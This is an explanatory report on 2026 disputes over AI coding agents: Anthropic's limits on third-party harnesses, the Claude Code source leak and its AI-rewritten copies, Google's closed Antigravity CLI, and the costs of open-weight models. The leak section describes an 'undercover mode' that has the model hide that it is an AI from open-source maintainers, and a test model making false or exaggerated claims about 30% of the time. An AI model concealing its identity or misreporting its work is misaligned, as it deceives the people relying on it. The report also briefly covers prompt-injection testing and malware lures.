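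Linked billing, the last row of the table, dates from November 17. It lets an outside app charge its Claude use to the customer's own API account, so the app's maker no longer has to pay first and resell, according to IT之家's *Claude 关联计费测试上线，第三方应用 AI 消费能“按需结算”*. Customers must set a monthly limit of no more than $50 for apps still in testing. They can't use the October credit for linked billing, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* Anthropic therefore now offers outside tools an official way to bill its customers, but at API prices.

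### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave different reasons at different times. In January, Shihipar mostly cited support problems. Claude Code sends Anthropic telemetry (data on how the program is running), but the outside harnesses did not. Shihipar argued that their unusual traffic without this data made it harder to trace faults, set rate limits and help customers. The mistaken bans lend some support to this argument, since Anthropic's filters could not reliably distinguish paying OpenCode users from abusers.

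In April, Anthropic's stated reason was capacity. It complained of an "outsized strain" on its systems, as quoted in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic removes OpenClaw from Claude plans, adds extra charges for use* (2026), and Cherny wrote that the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". The shortage was probably real, since Anthropic had already tightened its session limits for everyone at peak times, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*.

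Still, the capacity argument also applies to Claude Code, which can run all night. VentureBeat traced part of its rise in popularity to a plug-in that kept Claude working in a loop until the code passed its tests. If long automated runs were the problem, Anthropic should have charged for its own `claude -p` the same way it did for OpenClaw. It proposed this in May but then suspended the plan.

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile", and some subscribers cancelled. They had paid for a certain amount of usage and felt entitled to it in whichever program they preferred. Others thought Anthropic had been lenient. A developer known as banteg noted that the company could have closed the accounts or charged their owners at API prices after the fact.

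The other complaint was lock-in. Invidious Musings preferred OpenCode's interface to Claude Code's but could not use a Claude plan with it, and argued that a captive audience lets Anthropic neglect its own program. *A Claude Code Subscription Is Not a Developer Credential* adds that an agent accumulates a record of a person's projects, preferences and past decisions as they work with it. If that record sits in Anthropic's products, moving to a competitor becomes harder, whereas someone who works in OpenCode can switch models and keep most of their set-up. The lock-in motive is an inference from Anthropic's product decisions, and no one at the company has given it as a reason. But it does explain why Anthropic would turn away an outside harness that used its servers efficiently, which concerns about capacity do not.

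By the companies' own account, these limits were commercial and operational. Shihipar used the word "safeguards" and Anthropic used "abuse", but both were referring to programs that posed as Claude Code and to the misuse of accounts. Neither Shihipar nor Cherny argued that OpenCode or OpenClaw made Claude more dangerous to the public. Anthropic could have argued this, since a company may notice attackers more easily if it knows which program is sending a request and how that program behaves. But its offer to OpenClaw users would have weakened the argument, because they could keep using the same agent and models if they paid API prices.

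### ChatGPT plans inside OpenCode

OpenAI, by contrast, publicly endorsed support for outside tools and worked with OpenCode to let people use a ChatGPT Plus or Pro plan in the program through Codex. OpenCode added this in version 1.1.11, released within about a day of Anthropic's block. By February, OpenAI had extended the arrangement to two other coding agents, OpenHands and RooCode, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised continued support for OpenClaw, which was to move to an open-source foundation.

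The decision was also commercial, because OpenAI was trying to win programmers from Anthropic, which had just annoyed many of them. When the May credit caused more complaints, Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. OpenAI may also have been better placed to absorb the cost. Axios reported in May that Anthropic was struggling to find enough computing capacity because it had been the first choice of the programmers who use agents most. A former employee of several AI laboratories told Axios that Anthropic emphasised efficiency, while people at OpenAI assumed that Altman could always raise more money.

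OpenAI could face the same costs if enough people leave agents running on ChatGPT plans, and Axios expected every provider to end unlimited use eventually. OpenAI has also shown with Cursor that it is willing to withdraw direct access from a particular company. It had not done so to OpenCode by September 2026, when OpenCode's home page still advertised the ChatGPT Plus and Pro login.

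## The Claude Code source leak and the rewritten copies

Twelve days after OpenCode removed its Claude login, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source. Version 2.1.88 included a debugging file that led to about 512,000 lines of code, which a security researcher noticed on March 31, 2026. Developers copied the code to GitHub, and Anthropic sought the copies' removal under copyright law. But within hours one developer had used an AI tool to rewrite the program in another programming language, and it is much less clear whether copyright covers that version.

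### How a debugging file exposed the code

Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, with descriptive names and comments. Before a release, a bundler compresses their work into JavaScript that computers can run but people find hard to read. According to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026), a source map links the compressed version back to the original files so that programmers can trace a fault to the right line. The source map normally stays inside the company.

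Everyone who downloaded version 2.1.88 of Claude Code from npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, also received a source map of about 60 megabytes. The file pointed to a publicly downloadable ZIP archive of the complete source on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on, creates source maps unless developers switch them off. The researcher, Chaofan Shou, posted the discovery on X, and a post sharing the code drew more than 30 million views.

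Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny explained that the team had got one of the few manual steps in the release process wrong. He said that no one was fired and that he wanted to prevent a repeat with more automation and with Claude checking the results. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) points out that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, so Anthropic had less excuse than this account suggests.

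### What the files contained

The archive held the harness, in roughly 1,900 files. Readers found about 40 tools, each with its own permission check, and a component of some 46,000 lines that manages requests to the model. They could also see how Claude Code's memory works. *Inside Claude Code* describes a short index that is always in the model's context, longer notes that the program loads when needed, and old transcripts that it can search.

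The leaked code included finished and half-finished features that were switched off. One, called Kairos, would keep Claude Code working in the background while its user was away. Another would send demanding planning jobs to Anthropic's servers, and a third was a cartoon pet that commented on the user's work. Cherny said that most such experiments never reach customers and that Anthropic was undecided about Kairos. The files also contained a test result for an unreleased model, code-named Capybara. The rate of false or exaggerated claims was about 30% for its eighth version, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.

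The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The security company Zscaler (2026) adds that the files did not include Anthropic's safety pipelines either. Anyone who got the leaked program running would still have needed an account to use Claude with it.

The leak revealed that Claude Code searched users' messages for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks" and logged a match as a negative experience, which Anthropic had not told them, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*. Cherny confirmed this and said the team used the figure to judge whether people were having a good time. The code also had an undisclosed "undercover mode" for work on public open-source projects, with instructions for the model not to mention internal code names or that it was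 an AI, though the people who run those projects might reasonably have wanted to know they were dealing with one.

### One takedown notice and 8,100 repositories

On the evening of March 31, GitHub received a takedown notice from Anthropic under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This American law shields a website from liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material when a copyright holder complains. GitHub considers this one of the most important protections for platforms like it. The complainant must identify the original work and the infringing copy and state in good faith that the use is unauthorised, but no judge reviews the claim before the material is removed.

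The notice concerned a repository (a project's files and their history) where a user called nirholas had posted the leaked code, along with about 100 of its forks (linked copies, whether or not their owners change them). GitHub disabled far more repositories than Anthropic had listed. Its published record, quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, describes action against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". The figure counts repositories, though many later accounts give it as the number of notices.

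PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled the whole network of more than 100 repositories after one complaint because Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. But an Anthropic spokesperson said in *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* that the nirholas repository belonged to the same network as Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. Thousands of people had forked the public repository legitimately. Daniel San's fork contained only documentation, examples and skills (reusable instructions for the agent), and Theo Browne had only edited a skill in his.

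Cherny said that Anthropic had not intended to disable so many repositories, and the company narrowed its takedown request to the one repository and 96 forks. These were only about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled, and it restored the rest. The spokesperson's explanation is believable, but GitHub was acting on Anthropic's statement about the forks, which the company evidently hadn't checked. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the takedown DMCA abuse.

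GitHub's way of handling takedown notices makes mistakes like this likely. In 2025 it processed 2,661 notices that affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice, according to figures in Jenkins's *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (2026). Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* reports that in November 2026 a single notice about four files in a tool for game players affected roughly 102,000 repositories.

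The takedown also failed to contain the leak. Copies stayed up elsewhere on GitHub and appeared on Codeberg, a German site where the American law does not directly apply.

### How Sigrid Jin produced claw-code

Sigrid Jin, a South Korean student and developer, was already known as a heavy user of Claude Code, having used 25 billion tokens. In the early hours after the leak, Jin rebuilt the core of the program in Python using OpenAI's Codex and oh-my-codex, a tool that coordinates AI agents, and put the result online as claw-code before sunrise. It collected 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in a day, faster than any project before it.

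Jin later moved the project to a third language. A copy of *Claw Code* is 96% Rust and carries a notice that it claims no ownership of the original Claude Code source and has no connection with Anthropic. xAI had given Jin credit for its Grok models, which Jin said "greatly helped" with the rewrite. (PiunikaWeb also presented OpenCode as a product of the leak, but OpenCode had come out in 2025.)

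The project's history counts against it. heise online found that the repository where a snapshot of the leaked code first appeared now held what seemed to be somebody else's Python rewrite, and removed its link as a precaution. Jenkins quotes the project's disclaimer, which acknowledges the leak as part of the project's background and stresses that the repository now centres on Python instead of the exposed TypeScript.

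### Whether Anthropic owns code that Claude wrote

Anthropic can use copyright against a copy only if it holds copyright in the original. American law protects only works by human authors, and Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code. Cherny had also said publicly that Claude had written all of his recent contributions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its 100% vibe coded computer programs* (2026) pointed out that it was awkward to advertise this while sending copyright notices, since a program written entirely by an AI might have no copyright.

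The leading case concerns an image that Stephen Thaler tried to register with his AI system named as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* notes that Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the courts never had to decide how much human contribution copyright requires. Evren (2026) adds that no court has yet applied the human-authorship rule to the output of a coding agent.

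The Copyright Office holds that prompts alone are not enough for copyright protection, because the user has too little control over what the system does with them. A person can get protection by substantially reworking the output, or by selecting and arranging it creatively. For software, Evren suggests, this could mean choosing the program's structure, rejecting some of what the AI proposed and reorganising the rest. A developer who asks for a feature in one line, runs the tests and accepts the result has probably not done enough to qualify.

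Anthropic's copyright position is stronger than the 90% figure suggests. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, argues that the company can probably claim copyright, with significant caveats, because the human-authored parts would still be protected, though only those parts. If people wrote a tenth of the lines, Anthropic would own about 51,000 lines as their employer. Someone who uploads the whole program copies those lines too, so the takedown of exact copies seems sound even if AI-written code gets no protection. The same reasoning may not apply to a rewrite, which may contain none of the protected lines.

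A ruling that bears on this could come from *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in which the artist Jason Allen is suing over an image that he made with more than 600 prompts and then edited. The Copyright Office told the court in January that the image as the AI system produced it "is not copyrightable" (US Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026)). The case was still undecided on November 25, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

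### Whether an AI rewrite is a copy

If Anthropic does own the code, copyright protects how its programmers expressed their ideas, but not the ideas or functions themselves. Any programmer may build an agent that keeps a short index of its memories and loads the details when needed, but may not copy Anthropic's code for doing this. Changing the language doesn't always avoid infringement, because a Python version that follows the TypeScript function by function could be an unauthorised adaptation, just as a French translation of an English novel would be.

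Companies that want to reproduce a rival's program safely often use a clean room. One group studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second group, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. Any resemblance between the two programs must then come from the task itself or from the description. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), Altai discovered that one of its programmers had used a competitor's code. It had other programmers rewrite those parts without access to the old version, and the court found that the new program did not infringe.

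Defenders of claw-code say it meets this standard. wshoffner writes in *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* that Anthropic "can't touch those rewrites". According to the project, independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in claw-code. But Jenkins replies that nobody can settle the matter without comparing the two programs directly. An audit for identical lines would also miss a close translation, because hardly any line of Python is identical to a line of TypeScript.

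Whether the Python version is an adaptation or independent work depends largely on what Codex was given. Freire describes Jin as having translated the entire codebase with an AI tool, which sounds like an adaptation. Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, describes a core architecture rebuilt from scratch, which sounds like independent work. If Codex read the leaked files and wrote the Python in the same session, this was not a clean-room rewrite in the usual sense. Jin could have come closer by having one session describe the code and giving only that description to another, but published accounts of the night don't mention such a step.

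Even two separate sessions might not satisfy a court, because the model could have learned the original code during training. Open-source developers argued over this in early 2026, after a developer used Claude to rewrite chardet, a Python library for detecting text encodings. The original licence required anyone who distributed a changed version to share its source. The developer released the rewrite under the MIT licence and called it a clean-room version, but critics objected that Claude had probably trained on the original. The dispute never reached a court.

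Even if claw-code copies protected material, Jin could argue fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of the Java programming interface so that programmers could apply what they already knew on a new platform. In older cases about video games, courts allowed copying that was necessary to make products work together. Neither precedent fits claw-code well. OpenCode's developers had built a similar agent without the leaked code, so the copying was hardly necessary, and a free imitation could take subscribers from Anthropic. In Jin's favour, claw-code is open source and works with models from several companies, and Jin argued that sharing such tools lets doctors and lawyers build software for themselves.

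Anthropic also had a possible claim under trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The Innovation Attorney, in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, considers that claim severely weakened because Anthropic itself published the code.

No ruling or settlement over claw-code appears to have followed. The most closely related decision came on September 16, when a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims in *Doe v. GitHub*. Programmers had complained that GitHub's Copilot reproduced their code without the required attribution. The ruling doesn't decide whether an AI rewrite infringes copyright. Anthropic cited it a day later in its defence against music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

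Anthropic therefore has reasons to be careful about suing Jin. It defends training its models on other people's work as fair use, and Ball notes that critics quickly pointed out the contradiction. A court might also use the case to rule that copyright does not protect most of Claude Code. Jin would not gain much from that ruling either, because the same reasoning would apply to claw-code, much of which Codex wrote.

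### What competitors learned

Axios judged that the leak would not ruin Anthropic but gave every competitor "a free engineering education". Rivals could see how a successful agent divides work among several copies of a model and how it shortens a long conversation while keeping track of it. The unfinished features probably mattered more, because they revealed what Anthropic was planning.

The code was less secret than the headlines implied. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that every download already contained the compressed JavaScript, with the prompts as readable text inside it. InfoQ accepted this but thought that the original names, comments and file structure made a real difference. That seems right for a small team, which would have needed weeks to untangle the compressed version, but a large laboratory could have assigned people or an agent to the job long before the leak.

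It is hard to say whether any rival improved its product because of the leak. A company that borrowed an idea would be unlikely to admit it, and rivals could already learn from the code of several open-source agents. The value of the leak also depends on how much a harness adds to the model inside it.

### Malware disguised as the leaked code

Criminals could profit from the leak without using the code. Within 24 hours, they had put up fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories on GitHub, according to Trend Micro (2026). One was advertised as a version with paid features unlocked and no message limits, and it appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. People who ran the download installed programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency and let the attackers route their own traffic through the victim's computer.

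Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) counted 533 downloads of the latest version of the file by April 7. The total must be higher because the attackers had replaced earlier versions, whose counts are lost. Some of the downloads, however, will have been by security researchers. The same group had been active since February and had imitated more than 25 software brands. Without the leak, it would presumably have used another product as bait, perhaps with fewer downloads.

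### Whether secrecy protected anyone

Like Tanium, Zscaler expected the source to help attackers, and warned that it would make flaws in Claude Code's permission handling easier to exploit. The flaws Zscaler listed by name were known before March 31, so people had found them without the source, though having it surely saves an attacker time.

The Trajectory Labs tests in July, nearly four months after the leak, also suggest that the defences against prompt injection did not depend heavily on keeping the source code secret, since most of the resistance came from the models, which had not leaked. The evidence is only indirect, because Trajectory Labs was not measuring the effect of the leak.

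An accidental release is worse for independent reviewers than a deliberate one like Codex CLI's. The leaked Claude Code source remained Anthropic's property, and Zscaler told its readers not to download, build or run it. Criminals had no reason to stay away, but researchers at companies with cautious lawyers would have done so.

Secrecy protected Anthropic's product plans and spared it some embarrassment. The benefit to users is less clear. They learned from the leak that the program logged when they seemed to be in a bad mood.

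## Google's replacement of Gemini CLI with a closed tool

Google deliberately released Gemini CLI's source code in June 2025, unlike Anthropic, which never meant to publish Claude Code's. Gemini CLI had the same Apache 2.0 licence as Codex CLI. Less than a year later, without changing that licence, Google stopped serving most of Gemini CLI's users and directed them to Antigravity CLI, a new agent whose source it has not published.

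### The terms of the withdrawal

In its launch announcement, *Gemini CLI*, Google told developers they could inspect the code and check its security themselves, and invited them to report bugs and submit improvements. Developers could also use the program for free by signing in with a personal Google account, which gave them a Gemini Code Assist licence, according to InfoQ (2025). Google set the free limit at 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. Fixing the failing tests in the earlier Claude Code example took four requests, so the daily limit would have covered about 250 jobs of that size.

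Google announced the change at its I/O conference on May 19, 2026. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) wrote in *An important update* that on June 18 Gemini CLI would stop serving free users with personal accounts and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra. These users had 30 days to move to Antigravity CLI, which Google released on the day of the announcement. Organisations with a Standard or Enterprise licence for Gemini Code Assist kept their access, and Google promised them the latest Gemini models. People with paid API keys could also continue using Gemini CLI.

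Google withdrew Gemini CLI from people on free and flat-rate personal plans, and kept it for businesses and for customers who pay by the token. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) describes this as a cut-off that spared those who pay, which isn't quite right because Pro and Ultra subscribers were paying too.

| Way of using Gemini CLI | Since June 18, 2026 |
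|---|---|
| Personal Google account, free of charge | No longer works |
| Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription | No longer works |
| Free API key from Google AI Studio | Still worked in October, with a small daily cap |
| Paid API key | Works, at API prices |
| Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licence | Unchanged |

### Why the licence did not protect access

Gemini CLI's licence, like Codex CLI's, covers only the program. The login and free quota belonged to Google's service, so Google could withdraw them without changing the licence, by changing which logins its servers accepted. *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* (Vigliarolo, 2026) reports that Dmitry Lyalin, the product manager, assured developers on GitHub that the code was still available under Apache 2.0.

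A fork can't restore the old arrangement, because it would depend on the same "Login with Google" option, which Google no longer accepts for Gemini CLI.

Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* reports that a free key from AI Studio, Google's site for developers, still worked in an October test, but a single task used up the day's allowance for the Flash model. Google's May announcement promised continued access only for paid keys, so people who rely on a free key have no assurance that it will keep working.

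Users of Gemini CLI were also more exposed to a loss of access than users of OpenCode. When OpenCode lost its Claude login, people could choose another company's model and carry on in the same program. Gemini CLI works only with Gemini models, so to switch, its users would have had to change the code or find a fork that already supported other models.

### What contributors had granted

Lyalin and Mullen thanked a community that included hundreds of contributors and mentioned 6,000 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project has accepted. Google has not published how many of the 6,000 came from outside the company. Not all of the project's pull requests come from outsiders. Mullen, a Google engineer, appears many times in the release notes, and an automated account submits pull requests for routine jobs such as updating version numbers. That account submitted three of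 the 17 changes in the October release listed in Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Outside contributors to Gemini CLI kept the copyright in their work, but Apache 2.0 lets any company use it in a closed product, and contributors can't withdraw that permission. Google has wider rights than other companies because it requires every contributor to sign its Contributor License Agreement, which gives Google a direct copyright licence that it can pass on to others.

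Suppose an outside developer improved how Gemini CLI reads large files. Google could include her code in Antigravity CLI under the agreement, without relying on Apache 2.0 or having to follow its conditions on notices. It would not owe her money or access to the finished program's source. She could use Apache 2.0 to build a closed product from the whole of Gemini CLI, including everything Google's staff wrote, though few contributors could make much use of that right.

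Even an open-source licence requiring people to share their changes would have given her little extra leverage over Google, because the agreement would still have let the company use her code on other terms. Google could also have written a new program that used the same ideas.

Vigliarolo reports that some developers on GitHub accused Google of using their contributions to improve a closed product. It is hard to tell how much of their code Google reused. Gemini CLI is written in TypeScript and Antigravity CLI in Go, so Google can't have just copied the files. It could have translated parts of the code, which Apache 2.0 allows. It did keep several of the old program's main features, such as skills, subagents and extensions. Lyalin and Mullen acknowledged learning a lot from the community, though no software licence would have required Google to pay for what it learned.

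Himanshu Kumar had a small fix to Gemini CLI accepted the day before the announcement. In *My PR Merged Into a Graveyard*, Kumar (2026) accuses Google of treating open source as an "acquisition funnel", in which a company attracts contributors with an open tool, tests the idea and then releases a closed successor. Kumar could read what Gemini CLI did to his files, audit it before using it on important code and add whatever his team needed. He can only send feedback on Antigravity CLI and hope Google acts on it.

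Kumar overstates the damage when he calls the repository "archived and frozen". Google went on releasing new versions for months, and anyone can still read and fork them. His complaint is stronger when applied to the successor, since most personal users now have to rely on a program they cannot inspect. In the FreeBSD forum thread *Google antigravity-cli*, a user explains that nobody can compile the program for FreeBSD because the code isn't public. The user got it running through Linux emulation, but only with its sandbox features switched off.

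### Google's case for a single product

Lyalin and Mullen argued that developers had outgrown a program designed for early 2025. Developers now wanted several agents that could divide a large job and communicate with one another, they said, so the terminal tool had to share a backend with Google's other products. Antigravity CLI uses the same harness as the Antigravity 2.0 desktop app, so improvements to the core agent reach both. It can also run several agents in the background while the developer keeps working in the terminal.

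Kumar, though angry, accepts much of this. He thinks that coordinating five agents on one codebase requires shared infrastructure, and that Gemini CLI was noticeably slow.

FOSS Force replies that Google's argument for a single product makes little sense if the company still maintains Gemini CLI for paying organisations. Google could answer that maintaining an old program takes far less work than developing two in parallel. But if maintaining it takes little work, Google could also have kept accepting personal logins. Google's argument explains why it built Antigravity CLI, but not why it made subscribers switch within 30 days.

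The argument also doesn't explain why the terminal program is closed source. Part of the Antigravity harness runs on Google's servers, and Google could have kept that part private while publishing the terminal program's source code.

Cost may explain more of the decision. The users who lost access were those Google could not bill by the token, and Anthropic drew a similar line in its dispute with outside agents. Google did not give cost as a reason, and it still offers free and flat-rate access to Antigravity. But the new quotas depend on how much work the agent does, so they should track Google's costs better than a count of requests.

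Gergely Orosz (2026) also criticised the launch in *The Pulse*. He wrote that Google had removed its Gemini 3.5 Flash model from Gemini CLI to force people to move, that it offered no way to carry over settings, and that Antigravity CLI didn't support ACP, the protocol that lets editors such as Zed control an agent. Google's announcement did, however, link to a migration guide.

Google has since fixed some of this. Terminal Trove's *Antigravity CLI* (2026) lists support for ACP and reports that the program ranked fourth on the Terminal-Bench 4.1 coding benchmark in late October, scoring 64.5% with Gemini 4 Carbon. The score reflects the model as well as the harness, so it doesn't show that the new harness is better than the old one.

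### What Qwen Code kept

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba had started its own version of Gemini CLI long before the withdrawal. The team made its first public commit on July 22, 2025, weeks after Google released the tool, and kept a copy of Google's introduction in the repository (Qwen, 2025). It didn't need Google's permission because Gemini CLI was licensed under Apache 2.0.

The Qwen team now names Gemini CLI 0.8.2 as its base and says it stopped taking Google's updates with Qwen Code 0.1. Judging by Google's weekly version numbers, 0.8.2 dates from about early autumn 2025, so the team must have imported changes for a couple of months before stopping.

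There appears to be no published count of the lines of code that the two programs still share, but they have certainly diverged. Gemini CLI had reached version 0.64.0 by mid-October 2026. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) list major changes made after the split, including a new scheduler for the agent's tools, a new system for managing the conversation, and sandboxes for Windows and Linux. Qwen Code would have these only if its developers copied or rebuilt them. Qwen Code also connects to several companies' models, which Gemini CLI does not.

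Because Qwen Code is now developed independently of Gemini CLI, it no longer receives Google's security fixes automatically. The licence allows Qwen to copy each fix, but someone has to notice it and adapt it to code that has changed. By contrast, *Tinfoil Code*, a 2025 fork of Qwen Code, differs from the original as little as possible so that it is easier to maintain.

Google's shutdown of personal logins in June did not affect Qwen Code's users, but they had already lost a free service of their own. On April 13, Qwen cut the daily quota for its free login from 1,000 requests to 100, and two days later it ended the free tier. The licence let users keep the program and connect it to a paid Alibaba plan, another hosting company or any provider for which they had an API key, but someone still had to pay for the model.

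Gemini CLI is still downloaded more often than Qwen Code, which is based on it. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding tools, reports that Gemini CLI averaged 290,000 npm downloads a week in the four weeks to October 25, while Qwen Code averaged 74,000 a week in the four weeks to October 18. These figures include repeated and automated installations, so they are a poor guide to the number of users.

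Gemini CLI is nonetheless in decline. It had 73,774 downloads in the last of those weeks, down from a peak of 946,000. The previous three weeks must have averaged about 360,000, a drop so sudden that it may partly reflect a change in automated downloads.

### Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI in autumn 2026

Google kept its promise to maintain Gemini CLI, at least until mid-October, so companies that pay for access were not left with abandoned software. It released new versions roughly every week, and many contained security fixes. An August version stopped the program from sending certain credentials over unencrypted connections. In September, Google tightened the sandbox, restricted what the agent may do in projects the user hasn't marked as trusted, and closed a route for prompt injection.

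Google's closed agent seems to have done some of this maintenance. In July and August, Google's developers added a system that uses an Antigravity agent to write fixes for Gemini CLI. A release later in August included 13 changes labelled "SSR Agent", all submitted by a developer who had worked on that system.

Support for new models is less certain. Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, but in a banner above its *Preview release* (2026) it warns that Gemini CLI "has not been optimized for Gemini 4 Argon" and directs people who want that model to Antigravity. This seems inconsistent with Google's promise in May to give its business customers the latest models.

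Antigravity's free plan has had a weekly quota since December 2025, when Google said that a larger weekly allowance would make users less likely to run out in the middle of a project (Google, 2025). Complex tasks use more of the quota than simple ones, so it can't be converted into a number of requests or compared directly with the 1,000 a day that Gemini CLI used to offer. According to Vigliarolo, several people reported in the week of the launch that they had used up their weekly allowance in a couple of requests. Those complaints may not reflect the current limits.

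Agentpedia's *Antigravity Plans, AI Credits & Overages Explained* (2026), checked against Google's documentation on October 30, adds that free users cannot use AI credits, the prepaid balance that lets subscribers continue past their limits. When free users use up their quota, they have to wait until the next week or subscribe. The Pro plan costs $19.99 a month, and its quota refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit.

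## Open agents running open-weight models

When Alibaba ended Qwen Code's free login in April, users kept the program but had to find another model provider. Developers can avoid this problem by running OpenCode with an open-weight model on their own hardware, without depending on any AI company. They need a machine large enough for the model, though, and the models that fit on ordinary machines are much less capable than the best ones.

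### What it costs to run the model

OpenCode is free, so the main expense is running the model. The model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. In a common compressed format, each billion parameters takes up about a gigabyte, and the conversation takes up more.

Small models can run on ordinary computers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can run Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, according to AI Central's *The Former Monopoly of Convenience*. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) tests Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. For larger models, AI Central points to Nvidia's DGX Spark, a $4,679 desktop computer that can hold models with up to 200 billion parameters, and estimates that a small team would recover the price within three months. That would be possible only if the team already spent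 about $1,560 a month on hosted models and could do the same work with a model that fits on the machine.

Developers can also rent a server. The Belgian research institute imec rented H200s, a type of data-centre processor, for its paper *Does your harness matter more than your model?*. Qwen3.8-27B ran on one H200 for $4.54 an hour, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a larger model from Z.ai, ran on four for $18.16 an hour. imec gave its agents 64 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. With Qwen, they finished the set in a little over two hours for about $9 to $10 and solved roughly half of the tasks. imec estimated that the same workload would cost around $98 at Anthropic's API prices.

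The low cost depends on keeping the server busy. imec ran eight agents on it at once, and their combined working time was 14.5 to 16.6 hours. A developer who ran the tasks one after another could pay up to $75, although a lone agent would probably work faster. Leaving the server on all month would cost about $3,300.

Most individuals would therefore do better with a hosting company that charges by the token. Eden AI lists GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, imec's cheapest run of that model would have cost about $30, compared with $23 on the rented server, and discounts for reused text would probably have narrowed the difference. OpenCode also sells a $10 monthly plan called Go that covers limited use. Users need a host's permission, but if one host refuses them, they can use the same model through another.

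In practice, most users need a hosting provider to run the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that vLLM, a program for serving models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors to run it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration with 64 or more. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, acknowledges that most people who have the weights can't run them. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as large, at 2.8 trillion parameters.

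| Model | Parameters | One way to run it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | A laptop with 16 GB of memory | The laptop and its electricity |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | One rented H200 | $4.54 an hour |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | Four rented H200s | $18.16 an hour |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | A hosting company | $0.15 per million tokens in, $0.50 out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's API | $2 per million tokens in, $10 out |

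### How much the harness adds

In 2024, the SWE-agent team showed that a specially designed interface helped a model fix software. A year later, the team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It runs the same loop as larger agents but gives the model only one tool, the command line, which already has commands for editing and searching files.

With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The original SWE-agent scored 12.5% on the full benchmark, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but most of the improvement must have come from better models. No company can keep people from having a working harness this simple, because a competent programmer could write one in an afternoon, though it would lack the permission settings and memory features of a program like Codex.

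imec's test is the best recent evidence on full-sized harnesses, because it kept the model fixed and ran the same tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved (of 64) | Tokens sent to the model | Server cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | 331 million | $9.40 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | 446 million | $10.26 | $0.31 |
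| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | 349 million | $10.16 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | 192 million | $22.80 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | 480 million | $45 | $1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | 366 million | $45 | $1.41 |

The largest difference between harnesses was five tasks. If an agent solves about half of 64 tasks, chance can easily move its score by four, so the test is weak evidence that any of the three harnesses makes a model more capable. Pi's results may be too high, because imec left out runs in which its agents got stuck repeating themselves until the system stopped them after four hours.

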